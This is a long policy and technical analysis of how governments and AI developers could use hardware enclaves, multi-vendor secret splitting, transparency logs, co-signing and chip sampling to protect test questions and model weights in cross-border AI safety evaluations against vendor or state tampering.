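The developers should worry more about who runs the data centre. If one of them is Google and the enclave is in Google's cloud, the rival's secrets are on a machine that Google can physically open. The chance that an ordinary attacker produces a valid report is then well above the 0.01 in the table. A data centre belonging to neither developer would solve most of this problem, even if it were American.

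A Chinese or European developer that puts its weights in an American cloud takes on a new legal risk, which a valid attestation does not reduce. A US agency would find it hard to order a company in Beijing or Paris to hand over its weights, unless the company had an American subsidiary with access to them. Once the weights are in an American cloud, the agency can serve an order on the cloud operator. This risk doesn't matter to developers that publish their weights anyway.

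The US government would have more to gain from a leading Chinese developer's weights than from a European one's. But a European developer should not rely too heavily on Europe's alliance with the United States. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the White House now judges partners by how they can help the United States win the AI race, and no longer treats shared values as enough.

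The danger is much smaller if the developer runs American chips in its own data centre, because it knows who is guarding the machine and a false key certified by Intel would not give anybody the weights. Altered firmware and hidden hardware flaws would still be risks. Ansari considers a backdoor that spreads through a whole production run the most serious threat from a state, since attacks on individual chips do not scale. That matters for an attack on thousands of owners, but a state that wanted one developer's weights would only need to attack that developer's chips.

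**An international body testing for many states** would collect secret questions from all its members, so one successful attack would expose all of the questions. It would also publish scores that affect competition between countries, so the US government might want an American model to look safe or a foreign one to look dangerous. A single forgery would mislead every member.

Because forgery would be possible, a government that disliked an accurate score could claim that Washington had arranged it, even if nobody had ever forged an attestation. The body could not disprove this with a valid attestation and would need evidence that does not depend on an American company.

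*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that enclave tests suitable for international inspectors are one to four years away. It says that NVIDIA's H100 already supports confidential computing on a single chip, but that its resistance to determined attackers is unclear and new chips may be necessary. TEE.fail confirmed that doubt a few months later. Ansari suggests holding governance hardware to the standard of nuclear inspection, which allows for attacks being possible as long as they leave traces. That standard can catch a state that opens up chips in its possession, but not a vendor that issues a false certificate, because the certificate leaves no mark on any chip.

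For now, an international body could reasonably use attestation to reassure its members about its own staff and the data centre's employees, but it should not present the same attestation as protection against the United States.

### A US evaluator offered Huawei enclaves

The roles can also be reversed. Suppose a Chinese developer invites the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test its model in an enclave on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, in a Chinese data centre. CAISI would bring secret questions about cyberattacks and receive a valid attestation signed with Huawei's key.

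The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would almost certainly refuse to rely on an attestation signed by a Chinese company. Its current mandate includes assessing adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the London defence institute RUSI. CAISI could hardly accept the company's signature as proof that the Chinese state was not reading its test questions.

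An American evaluator relying on Huawei's attestation would reason as the European evaluator does, but from different starting probabilities. China could already compel the developer to hand over the weights, so Huawei's role would not put them at further risk, but it would newly expose the evaluator's questions. Huawei's attestation would reduce ordinary tampering as much as Intel's does, and like Intel's, it would not show whether the vendor's own government had interfered.

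An American evaluator might start with a 20 per cent chance of state forgery, a 10 per cent chance of ordinary tampering and a 70 per cent chance of an honest enclave. If each case is as likely to produce a valid report as in the earlier example, the chance of state forgery after seeing one is about 22 per cent. A sound test is then about three and a half times as likely as a compromised one, compared with 81 times in that example.

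A European government has some grounds for giving the United States a lower starting figure than China. US companies can challenge orders in court, whereas Chinese vendors have no independent court in which to challenge orders under China's intelligence law. The American press has also exposed secret programmes before. These are judgements about the two countries' institutions, and no attestation contains evidence for them. A government in Asia or Latin America with good relations with both countries might reasonably see a smaller difference. American officials who would reject Huawei's attestation on principle are in a weak position to tell such a government that Intel's is sufficient.

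### What institutes and developers have said and done

Public statements about enclave testing are mostly about distrust between companies and evaluators. Isaac and colleagues wrote that Google's method lets independent organisations test advanced models "without compromising data sovereignty or security", and mentioned government bodies among the likely users. The claim is fair if the threat is Google acting alone. But European governments generally use "sovereignty" to mean protection from another state's law, and Google's pilots relied on American companies for the model, the cloud and the chips.

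Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, found that developers restrict access because of security concerns, which leaves outside evaluators without the information they need. Their seven categories of risk, beginning with theft of the model, mostly cover dangers to the developer, with less about the evaluator's secrets.

The US government is interested in the same technique. In March 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, announced that it would use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. It expects the work to inform voluntary standards. An American institute can reasonably treat American vendors as neutral because it does not fear its own government. A foreign institute that adopted the resulting standard would also adopt that assumption.

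Trask and colleagues hope attestation will one day need almost no human effort, like checking the lock icon a browser shows beside a secure web address. This would help with everyday tests, because the team found that legal agreements and code review now slow the work more than the hardware does. But a similar icon for attestation would look the same to an institute with harmless prompts and to a ministry with secrets about biological weapons, and only the institute should rely on it.

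Much cross-border testing so far has depended on developers' goodwill, without enclaves. Between May and August 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the British government prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without guardrails. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. Other governments have had less success, and Britain's own access has proved fragile:

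- In April 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had talks with the company but no direct access to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.
- On 1 July the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had not yet led to actual access after the US export ban, as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports.
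- In September ENISA began testing Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.
- Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British institute for testing beforehand, although similar American organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes this to the Financial Times.

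A foreign evaluator is thus far more likely to lose a test because it is denied access than because someone forges an attestation. The June controls cut off foreign users of the models as well as anyone who might have wanted the weights, so hiding the weights in an enclave might not have saved a European test, even though routine export rules would probably have allowed the test.

Experts have drawn different lessons from this. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trusted cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on the country's safety institute beyond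 the next two years "unserious". According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had already said in April that the country would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Such a group could pool its testing expertise but would still need American developers to supply the models.

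### The Paris Call

Governments and developers made their most prominent joint promise about outside testing in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Lists of signatories differ because the declaration stayed open after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, names nine states and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI.

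All the declaration's signatories endorse "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" under the oversight of national authorities. The developers make a weaker promise to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and only as far as this is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The declaration does not define who is qualified or who decides what is appropriate. It also does not cover how to keep an evaluator's questions secret, though the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

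*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are not listed among either the signatories or the non-signatories. The declaration therefore does not bind the state with legal power over most enclaves or the companies whose keys sign their attestations. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but the wording is loose enough that either could exclude the British institute from its next pre-release test without clearly breaking its promise.

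## Spreading trust across vendors and countries, and exposing secret changes

The Paris Call leaves the same few companies signing attestations, but relying parties can use chips already on sale and still depend less on any one of them. They can combine enclaves from several vendors, so that a forger needs help from more than one company. They can also refuse software that its maker has not published, which makes it harder to give one customer a secretly altered version.

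### Requiring agreement and splitting secrets

Suppose the European evaluator and the US developer run the same test in three enclaves from different vendors and accept the score only if all three report it. A forger who controls one enclave can block the result but cannot change it. If two matching scores are enough, one faulty enclave can no longer block the result, but a forger needs to control only two enclaves to fake a score.

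The scores may differ slightly even if nobody interferes, because chips from different vendors add long series of numbers in different orders and round them differently, which occasionally changes a model's answer. The parties would have to allow a small margin, and a forger could change the score within that margin. Intel and AMD enclaves for AI also usually use NVIDIA GPUs, so adding a second processor vendor does not make the test independent of NVIDIA.

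Every enclave that runs the test needs the questions and the weights in readable form, so requiring several enclaves to agree creates more places from which they can leak. Secret splitting avoids this by giving each enclave only a share. In Adi Shamir's method from 1979, the owner of the secret number 7 might draw the line *y* = 7 + 4*x* and give each of three enclaves one of the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, which gives 7 at *x* = 0. One point is not enough, because a line can be drawn through it and any possible secret. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret, and use more complex curves to require more shares.

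Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, built a device called Myst from 120 smart-card chips that hold shares of a key. The chips can sign and decrypt together without assembling the key, with a performance loss of less than 1 per cent. The key stays safe as long as one chip in the group is uncompromised, even if the owner does not know which one.

Splitting is much harder to apply to a model's weights. Enclaves can compute on shares of the weights using secure multi-party computation. Each enclave can add numbers by itself, but every multiplication requires the enclaves to exchange several rounds of messages, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for each word. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran such computations across Intel's SGX and TDX enclaves and CSV, the enclave of the Chinese chipmaker Hygon. On machine-learning tasks, it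 took at most 18 per cent longer than ordinary multi-party computation, which is already far slower than computing on readable data.

The parties could split the key that encrypts the weights, but one enclave would have to assemble it before the test could start, and that enclave could then leak everything.

The evaluator could also divide its secret questions among the three enclaves, so that a leak from one would expose only a third of them. But each enclave would still need all the weights, and no two enclaves would check the same answers unless the evaluator repeated some questions.

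### An example with correlated failures

The case for using several vendors depends on their failing independently. Mavroudis and colleagues calculate that if each of *k* suppliers fails with probability *p*, at least one is sound with probability 1 − *p<sup>k</sup>*. In an illustrative case, each vendor's enclave has a 5 per cent chance of failing by itself, and there is a 2 per cent chance that one state orders all three vendors to cooperate.

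| What goes wrong | Independent failures only | With the possible common order |
|---|---|---|
| A single enclave fails | 5% | 6.9% |
| All three fail, so a false score passes or a fully split secret leaks | 0.0125% | 2.0% |
| At least two of three fail, so a false score wins a majority | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| At least one of three leaks its full copy of the weights | 14.3% | 16.0% |

If no single government order covers all three vendors, using three instead of one reduces the chance of a false score from one in 20 to one in 8,000. The possibility of such an order raises the chance to about one in 50, and adding ten more American vendors would not lower it. Using three vendors also leaves the developer worse off, because copying the weights into three enclaves nearly triples the chance of a leak even if no government is involved.

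Replacing one of the three with a vendor beyond that state's reach has a much larger effect. If the new vendor also has a 5 per cent chance of failing on its own, the chance that all three fail drops from 2 per cent to about 0.11 per cent. Even a vendor four times as likely to fail would lower it to 0.45 per cent, so a distrusted foreign vendor can still be useful for attesting to a score. Such a vendor would be a very poor choice for storing weights, though, because with full copies in all three enclaves, the chance of a leak would rise to about 29 per cent.

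Even without a state order, one attack can work against enclaves from more than one vendor. The TEE.fail attack used the same cheap equipment against both Intel and AMD enclaves. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), a security engineer's blog post, describes another attack, PortPrint, that recognises program activity inside both vendors' enclaves.

The software is another shared weakness. CyberInsider reports that researchers found two serious flaws in the enclave program that the messaging service Signal uses to match users' address books. A malicious server operator could have exploited either flaw to steal the enclave's private key. Signal has fixed both, but running the same flawed program on three vendors' chips might have exposed all three enclaves to the same attack. The parties could have separate teams write the program for each enclave, though this would mean more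 code to review.

### Signal's key-recovery service

Signal built the best-known system that splits a secret among vendors. Users who lose their phones need to recover an encryption key with a short PIN, and Signal does not want to be able to read the key itself. Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, describe its third version, SVR3, which used three kinds of enclave in three clouds:

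| Enclave | Chip or system vendor | Cloud operator | Home jurisdiction of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | Intel | Microsoft | United States |
| SEV-SNP | AMD | Google | United States |
| Nitro | Amazon | Amazon | United States |

To recover a key, the user's phone first checks each enclave's attestation against values built into the app. It then sends each enclave a disguised form of the PIN. Each enclave applies its own secret key to the disguised PIN and returns the result, without learning the PIN or whether it was correct. The phone combines the three results to recover the user's key. After a fixed number of guesses, the enclaves delete what they hold, so nobody can try every PIN.

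An attacker who controlled two of the enclaves and their clouds could not recover the key. One who controlled all three could ignore the limit on guesses and try all 10,000 possible four-digit PINs. Recovering a key took a legitimate user about a third of a second, and the servers cost a quarter of a US cent per user per year.

Connell and colleagues designed the system to resist malicious insiders at Signal, cloud operators and outside hackers. The US government could try to act through all three operators at once, and Signal is also a US organisation. *Does Signal's secure value recovery really work* (2020), a blog post about an earlier version, raised that concern and identified Intel's signature on the attestation key as a possible point of attack. Some servers in the team's performance tests were in Europe and Asia, but American companies ran them.

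Even so, the design would make an order harder to carry out than it would be with a single cloud. Officials would need cooperation from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and a successful court challenge by any one of them would protect the key. More people would also know about the operation. This advantage depends on at least one company resisting.

The same rule makes the service easier to interrupt. Recovery needs all three enclaves, so if one cloud provider cut off access, recovery would stop for everyone. Signal accepted this openly, writing in its description of the software that it will "happily discard every secret in the system" to avoid leaking one. An international evaluation body that required agreement among American, Chinese and European enclaves would likewise give each of those governments a way to stop a test.

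Signal had released an initial version of SVR3 to millions of users by 2024, but openSUSE's *File libsignal.changes of Package libsignal* (2026), which reproduces Signal's release notes, shows that Signal removed SVR3 from its apps in January 2025 and had dropped all support for it by April. The notes give no reason. In February 2026 Signal was still updating the previous version, SVR2, which relies on a single vendor's enclave, Intel's SGX. SVR3 showed that splitting a small secret among vendors is cheap and fast, but it never spread the secret across countries.

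Gupta, Kaptchuk and Miers (2026) warn in *Deploying decryption oracles for fun and non-profit* that backup systems built on enclaves depend on a few vendor keys whose compromise would be "catastrophic". They propose replacing the backup servers regularly and having each new one generate its own key. This method works on ordinary hardware and could protect an evaluator's stored encryption keys without any chip vendor's signature, but it would not help once a model has to run.

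### Enclaves from outside the United States

An evaluator who wants a vendor beyond American jurisdiction has few choices.

| Option | Availability | Use for testing a large model | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture | A design that chip companies license and build into their own processors | Depends on the chip, and on a GPU that can attest itself | Mainly that of the company that builds the chip and holds its keys |
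| Huawei's server processors | On sale, mostly in China | Would also need an enclave on Huawei's AI chips | China |
| Hygon's CSV | On sale, mostly in China | Works for small computations and key storage; has the same need for an AI chip | China |

Arm's older and much more common technology, TrustZone, is a poor substitute. Ménétrey and colleagues found that it provides only one protected area per machine and has no built-in way to attest to a distant party. The newer architecture fixes both problems. The French company SiPearl has designed its Rhea1 server processor around an Arm core that predates the newer architecture. Fujitsu of Japan has announced MONAKA, a processor that supports it, for 2027. A Japanese root of trust would be a useful addition for a European evaluator, though the test would probably still need NVIDIA GPUs.

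Hygon depends more on American technology than its location suggests, because its first processors used a design licensed from AMD. A flaw that both companies' chips inherited from that design could defeat both enclaves. For protection against government orders, however, who owns the signing keys now matters more than where the design came from, and Hygon is subject to the Chinese government's authority.

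Xu and colleagues' experiments show that Hygon and Intel enclaves can work together, but two of their three platforms were Intel's. The system needs 3*t* + 1 machines to tolerate *t* compromised ones. To survive an order from any single government, it could use at most *t* machines from any one country's vendors. Three countries could supply at most 3*t* machines, one too few, so the system would need enclaves from vendors in at least four countries, which the market does not offer.

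TeeDAO also replaces the shares periodically, so that an attacker cannot combine shares stolen in different periods. It removes a machine when the vendor's published lists show a flaw in it. Removal is a sensible defence against hackers but a weak one against a vendor under a secret order, because that vendor would leave its machines on the approved list.

American law limits the choice further. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips without authorisation could violate US export rules. A US developer that ran its model on them would therefore risk breaking the law as well as losing the weights.

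Open-weight models avoid much of this conflict. Their weights are already public, so the parties can copy them into American and Chinese enclaves without revealing any secrets. If the parties can also accept the test questions being exposed, matching results from an NVIDIA machine and a Huawei machine could persuade two rival governments that a score was accurate, because neither government could easily compel both vendors.

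### Transparency logs and reproducible builds

Vendors and operators can make secret changes harder by publishing every version of their software in a transparency log before anyone uses it. A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove or alter them without detection. The operator combines the hashes of all the entries in a tree and signs the top hash, which would change if an old entry changed. A customer can check that a version is in a log of a million entries by verifying about 20 hashes.

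Browser makers already use such logs to expose false web certificates. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to enclaves. In its design, a small fixed program in each enclave runs the developer's application in a restricted area. Before a new version starts, the fixed program sends the version's hash to users and adds it to a permanent list. Users compare the lists from several enclaves, preferably on different vendors' chips. As long as at least one enclave is uncompromised, a hidden change will show up as a difference between the lists.

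In Dauterman and colleagues' prototype on AWS Nitro, these protections raised the time to sign from 10.2 to 15.8 milliseconds. The researchers acknowledge that the method gives only limited protection against a developer who puts a subtle backdoor into a published update.

Reproducible builds help outsiders look for such backdoors, because anyone can confirm that the logged file came from the source code they reviewed. But AMD and Intel publish the source of only part of the firmware beneath the enclave and keep their microcode closed. In Google's 2026 pilots, outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system. Without the source, outsiders can use the log only to confirm that every customer received the same file, which would still expose a special version made for one evaluator.

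Apple uses a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. According to *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth*, Apple logs every production build, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose attested measurements match the log. Apple also gives researchers a virtual environment in which to examine the software. Because the device checks the log before sending anything, it can refuse an unlogged build in time to protect the user's data. A customer who checks a log later may learn of the problem only after the secret has leaked.

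Apple also sends requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's network address and makes it harder to direct a particular user to a tampered server. An AI evaluator could not hide its identity as easily, because the developer has to know whose test it is running. Apple still supplies the hardware, writes the software and operates the service, so an order to Apple alone would cover all three.

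### Independent co-signing

An operator that controls the evaluator's connection could show the evaluator a false copy of the log that lists the altered software, while everyone else sees the real one. The evaluator would discover this only by comparing its copy with those that others see.

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, proposed a stronger arrangement in 2016, during the Apple–FBI dispute. Devices would accept an update only if the vendor and many independent witnesses had signed it. The witnesses would sign only what they had recorded publicly, so Apple could not have signed a secret tool for one phone without leaving copies with organisations around the world. They would not judge whether the software was safe. The signatures travel with the software, so a device can check them even if an attacker controls its network connection.

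In a prototype by Ford and his colleagues, more than 8,000 witnesses co-signed a statement in under two seconds. A later design from his group, CHAINIAC, added independent parties that rebuild the software from its source and confirm that the result matches the released binary.

For enclaves, the choice of witnesses matters more than their number. If the evaluator required signatures from seven of ten organisations, each in a different country, US officials who had ordered the vendor and the American witness to cooperate would still have to publish the altered software or persuade six foreign witnesses to sign it in secret. Officials have less reason to issue an order that depends on secrecy if the company cannot carry it out secretly.

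### Which forced signatures would come to light

| Secret act | Would a software log reveal it? | Would co-signing prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Give one customer a different application or operating system | Yes, if the customer rejects unlogged software | Yes |
| Sign special microcode with an ordinary version number | No, because attestation reports give the version number and no hash | Only if the chip itself demands the witnesses' signatures |
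| Certify a key outside genuine hardware | No | Only if witnesses also co-sign hardware certificates and check the chips |
| Keep a copy of a genuine chip's key | No | No |
| Leave a known flaw in "trusted" status | No | No |
| Hide a backdoor in the version everyone receives | The log preserves the evidence, but somebody has to find it | No, unless reviewers find it before the witnesses sign |

The false hardware certificate is the most serious gap, because a server with a falsely certified key can report the hash of the genuine, logged and co-signed software while running different software. Everything the evaluator looks up in the log will still match.

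Intel could publish a second log, listing every attestation certificate it issues. The evaluator would then reject any unlogged certificate, but Intel could log a false one, which would look like any other entry in a very long list. Somebody could recognise it only by comparing the log with reliable factory records or asking to see the chip. Because the entry is permanent, an investigator could still demand the chip years later, which makes eventual discovery more likely. Witnesses could also refuse to co-sign a certificate until they had tested the chip, but they would have to inspect chips physically.

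A copied key leaves even less evidence, because no one has to sign a new certificate. Flashbots explains that some manufacturers generate a chip's key outside the chip and then burn it in, which lets whoever generated the key keep a copy.

The problem in the second row of the table is easier to fix. Vendors could include a hash of the microcode in the attestation report and log each release. But altered microcode might report a false hash, so the chip would have to check the witnesses' signatures before loading the new version. Chips on sale today accept microcode signed by the vendor alone, and changing that would require the vendor's cooperation and probably new hardware.

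### Independent verification and release of keys

Logs and witnesses help only if somebody checks them before releasing secrets. The evaluator could run its own verification software, keep the key to its questions on its own server and release it only after that server had:

1. verified the chip's original report and the vendor's certificates;
2. compared the software's hash with one that the evaluator had built from source;
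3. confirmed that the software was in the public log and carried enough witnesses' signatures;
4. compared the chip's certificate with a record of machines that the evaluator and its partners had used before.

The last check offers some protection against a false hardware certificate. If evaluation institutes in several countries shared their records, a chip that nobody had seen before the day of a sensitive test would stand out. This would be weak evidence in a large cloud, where new machines appear constantly and certificates change with firmware updates. The evaluator could strengthen it by requiring a machine that had run many harmless tests, although this would not stop a vendor that had kept a copy of that machine's key.

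*Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* recommends a verifier separate from the cloud company and gives Intel's service as an example. Intel would then be verifying its own chips, so a European evaluator would do better to run the verification software itself.

Five European institutes, for example, could each hold a share of the key, with any three able to release it. A hacker or government would then have to get past three sets of checks to obtain the key early. However, all five institutes would still accept the same well-made forged attestation. Sharing the key protects it only until the enclave receives it, and after that the safety of the questions depends on the enclave.

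Running these checks takes expertise that many organisations lack. In an International Data Corporation (IDC) survey cited in the same blog post, 84 per cent of IT leaders named attestation validation as their main difficulty with confidential computing. According to the post, firmware and operating-system vendors also seldom publish signed lists of correct measurements. A shared European verification service would therefore make sense, provided each institute could repeat the service's checks.

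Verification would not detect an operator that observes a genuine enclave. TDXRay, a 2026 attack, recovered users' prompts word for word from a language model inside an Intel TDX enclave by tracking which parts of memory the model used as it converted text into tokens, the units it processes. The attestation was accurate throughout. A program that used memory in the same pattern for every prompt would reduce this leak, and the evaluator could check for that protection when reviewing the source code.

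### Contracts and statements about orders

A contract can require a vendor or operator to use only published software, tell the evaluator about any government order as soon as the law allows, and challenge orders in court, but it cannot make the company break a gag order. US law also protects companies that obey FISA directives from lawsuits, so the threat of damages would do little to deter help that the government compels. It would do more to deter voluntary help, because the company could not claim it was compelled. A contract can also require notice before service is cut off and time to retrieve encrypted files, although sanctions may override these terms.

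Some companies have regularly published a statement, known as a warrant canary, that they have never received a particular kind of secret order. If the statement disappears, readers can infer that an order has arrived. Reddit's transparency report for 2014 said the company had never received a national security letter or a FISA order. The next report omitted this, and the chief executive said he had been advised not to comment. Readers could infer that Reddit had probably received an order, but not what the government had asked for or whose data it wanted.

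A declaration about forced signing would be more useful to an evaluator. Intel could declare every month that it had never certified an attestation key held outside genuine hardware and had never signed firmware for a single customer. These acts should be rare enough that a missing declaration would justify stopping every sensitive test. A government might order Intel to keep publishing a declaration that had become false, but the order would face the same untested free-speech objection as an order to forge an attestation. The evaluator should also ask for a named executive to sign each declaration, because a person ordered to lie in their own name may be more likely to resist, by resigning or going to court, than a company that only has to stay silent.

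## Hardware that rival states could check for themselves

Logs, witnesses and signed declarations make it harder for a vendor to act in secret, but everyone who relies on them still uses that vendor's chips. Two rival states might each refuse to rely on the other's chips. Suppose the United States and China agree to test whether each other's most capable models can help with biological weapons. Each government wants to keep its test questions secret and protect its own developers' weights. China won't accept an attestation that leads back to NVIDIA, and the United States won't accept one that leads back to Huawei, because each assumes that the other may have altered the chips or kept copies of their keys.

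Two studies from July 2025 examine in detail how states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement if they did not trust the companies that made the hardware. One is by Baker and colleagues, and the other is by Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

### Checks built into the AI chip

Of the methods that Baker and colleagues compare, security features inside the AI chip give the clearest view of what the chip is doing. They can record the code, model and data directly, while an outside device has to infer them from network traffic or power use. But these features are also highly vulnerable to untrusted suppliers, because at least one state would be relying on a designer or factory that it suspects.

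Even without sabotage, the hardware's security record is poor. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Designers of AI chips put speed first, and nobody can patch a flaw in finished silicon. Replacing four million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A deliberate flaw would be worse than an accidental one because those who knew of it would not want to report it.

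A suspicious state can't determine whether the hardware is trustworthy by inspecting its own chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody has a non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip, which lie across dozens of layers. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical.

### Taking over the vendor's signing authority

A chip normally starts only with firmware that its vendor has signed. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's key and let whoever is checking the chip approve its firmware instead. In the US–Chinese example, the chip could require signatures from both governments. Neither could then load altered firmware alone, although either could block an urgent fix.

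Both governments would need the firmware's source code to know what they were signing, and they would need to know what measurements a healthy chip should report. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides start up a compliant machine together and record its measurements, so that they don't depend on the designer's reference values.

The vendor's certificates need similar treatment, or NVIDIA could still certify a false key. The two governments could watch each chip generate a new key, then jointly certify that key. This would close the gap that software logs leave, but the vendor would first have to build chips that allow it.

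Even after a transfer of keys, the states would still have to examine the hardware. Factories burn some startup code permanently into a chip, and that code could keep accepting a hidden vendor key after the official one was removed. Malicious firmware can also escape detection, because firmware takes part in its own measurement.

### Disclosing designs and comparing devices

The vendor could first disclose the chip's design so both states could search it for backdoors and weaknesses. Vendors would resist, because these designs are among their most valuable secrets. The states could examine the design files on a confidential system that reveals only the result, but Baker and colleagues point out that such a system is secure only if the checker already has other reasons to trust the system's hardware.

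An easier test, as with open-weight models, is to run the same program on an NVIDIA machine and a Huawei machine. Matching answers would support a score but could not reveal a leak. A chip that behaves normally until it receives a secret trigger would also pass.

### Cutting open a random sample

Laboratories can take a chip apart layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. The semiconductor industry already does this to investigate failures and in lawsuits over intellectual property. A modern chip may have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory with many copies could expose a different layer in each and scan them all at once. It could also examine only the part that handles security. Baker and colleagues still list matching a scanned layout to the original design files as an open research problem.

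Scanning destroys the chip, so the states can examine only a sample. If a share *p* of a large batch is altered and the laboratory opens *k* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The table shows how many chips the laboratory must open for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, and the cost of the destroyed chips at $30,000 each.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to open | Value destroyed |
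|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $899 million |

These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens. If it recognised only half of them, it would need to open about twice as many chips. Some sabotage is very hard to see. For example, changing the impurities that set a transistor's electrical behaviour leaves the wiring as it was. Ilhan and colleagues concluded in a 2026 survey that no single check on a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary (cited in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*).

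Sampling works best when an attacker has to alter many chips. Harack and colleagues warn that it fails when one altered chip is enough for the attack, for instance if that chip can read sensitive data from a whole group of machines. If one chip in 1,000 has been altered, opening 100 of the chips gives a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

A model evaluation is an easier case, because it needs few chips and the checkers can choose those at random too. Suppose the two governments buy 1,000 chips, open 100 and use eight of the rest for the test. If a saboteur alters a single chip, the chance that the test uses it is 0.8 per cent, and altering every chip guarantees detection. The saboteur does best by altering about nine. The laboratory then opens none of the nine 39 per cent of the time, and when that happens, the test has about an 8 per cent chance of using at least one of them. The saboteur's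 overall chance of success is therefore about 3 per cent, and the destroyed chips cost the two governments $3 million.

The sample must include CPUs as well as GPUs, because TEE.fail showed that an enclave with a genuine GPU is no safer than its CPU. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, covers AI accelerators but not CPUs, which is reasonable for counting AI chips.

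Sampling also can't expose a weakness that the designer put into every chip and disclosed in the design files, because each chip would match the files. It can't show whether the vendor kept a copy of a key either, since the copy would be stored outside the chip.

Inspectors could also watch production. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes visits to chip factories among its ten methods. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, and that the change would leave a paper trail. But a company like TSMC would be reluctant to show its most advanced processes to inspectors from a rival state, and Harack and colleagues doubt that such access is politically feasible.

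### What an open design does and does not prove

Open hardware would remove the argument over disclosure. OpenTitan is a published design for a small security chip that stores keys and checks firmware at startup. Caliptra, also published, has a similar purpose but is meant to be built into larger chips. According to Ansari, one proposal for governing AI chips recommends using either one in a separate processor that supervises the AI chip.

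RISC-V is open only as an instruction set, the published list of basic commands that a processor understands. Any company can build a RISC-V processor without a licence from Intel or Arm, but it can keep the rest of its design secret. A state that buys one avoids depending on a particular company's instruction set but may learn nothing about the circuits.

A fully open design lets both states look for flaws and lets a laboratory compare its scans of a chip with the design. But it doesn't prove that the factory followed the design, or that the open part controls anything. A manufacturer could add a genuine OpenTitan block as a decoy and let other circuits start the chip. Baker and colleagues say that the checker would have to confirm that the block is connected to the rest of the chip. Someone must also create and guard the keys. If the key comes from an untrusted factory, attestations could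 still be forged even though the design is open.

Open designs are more useful in small, separate devices than inside a leading AI chip. Harack and colleagues explain that laboratories can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, and that a device with a narrow task doesn't need the newest manufacturing process. Two governments could have such a device made in an older factory under joint supervision and cut open a few samples. They could not yet do the same for an NVIDIA or Huawei accelerator without giving up much of its speed.

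### Re-running a test in a jointly guarded data centre

The two states could check the chips' work instead of proving that the chips themselves can be trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, discusses this approach mainly as a way to detect secret training. The operator of a data centre records what its chips have done, and the checker repeats part of the work in a second data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the record is probably accurate.

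A model test could follow the same procedure:

1. The developer runs the test and commits itself to the weights, questions and answers by handing over their hashes.
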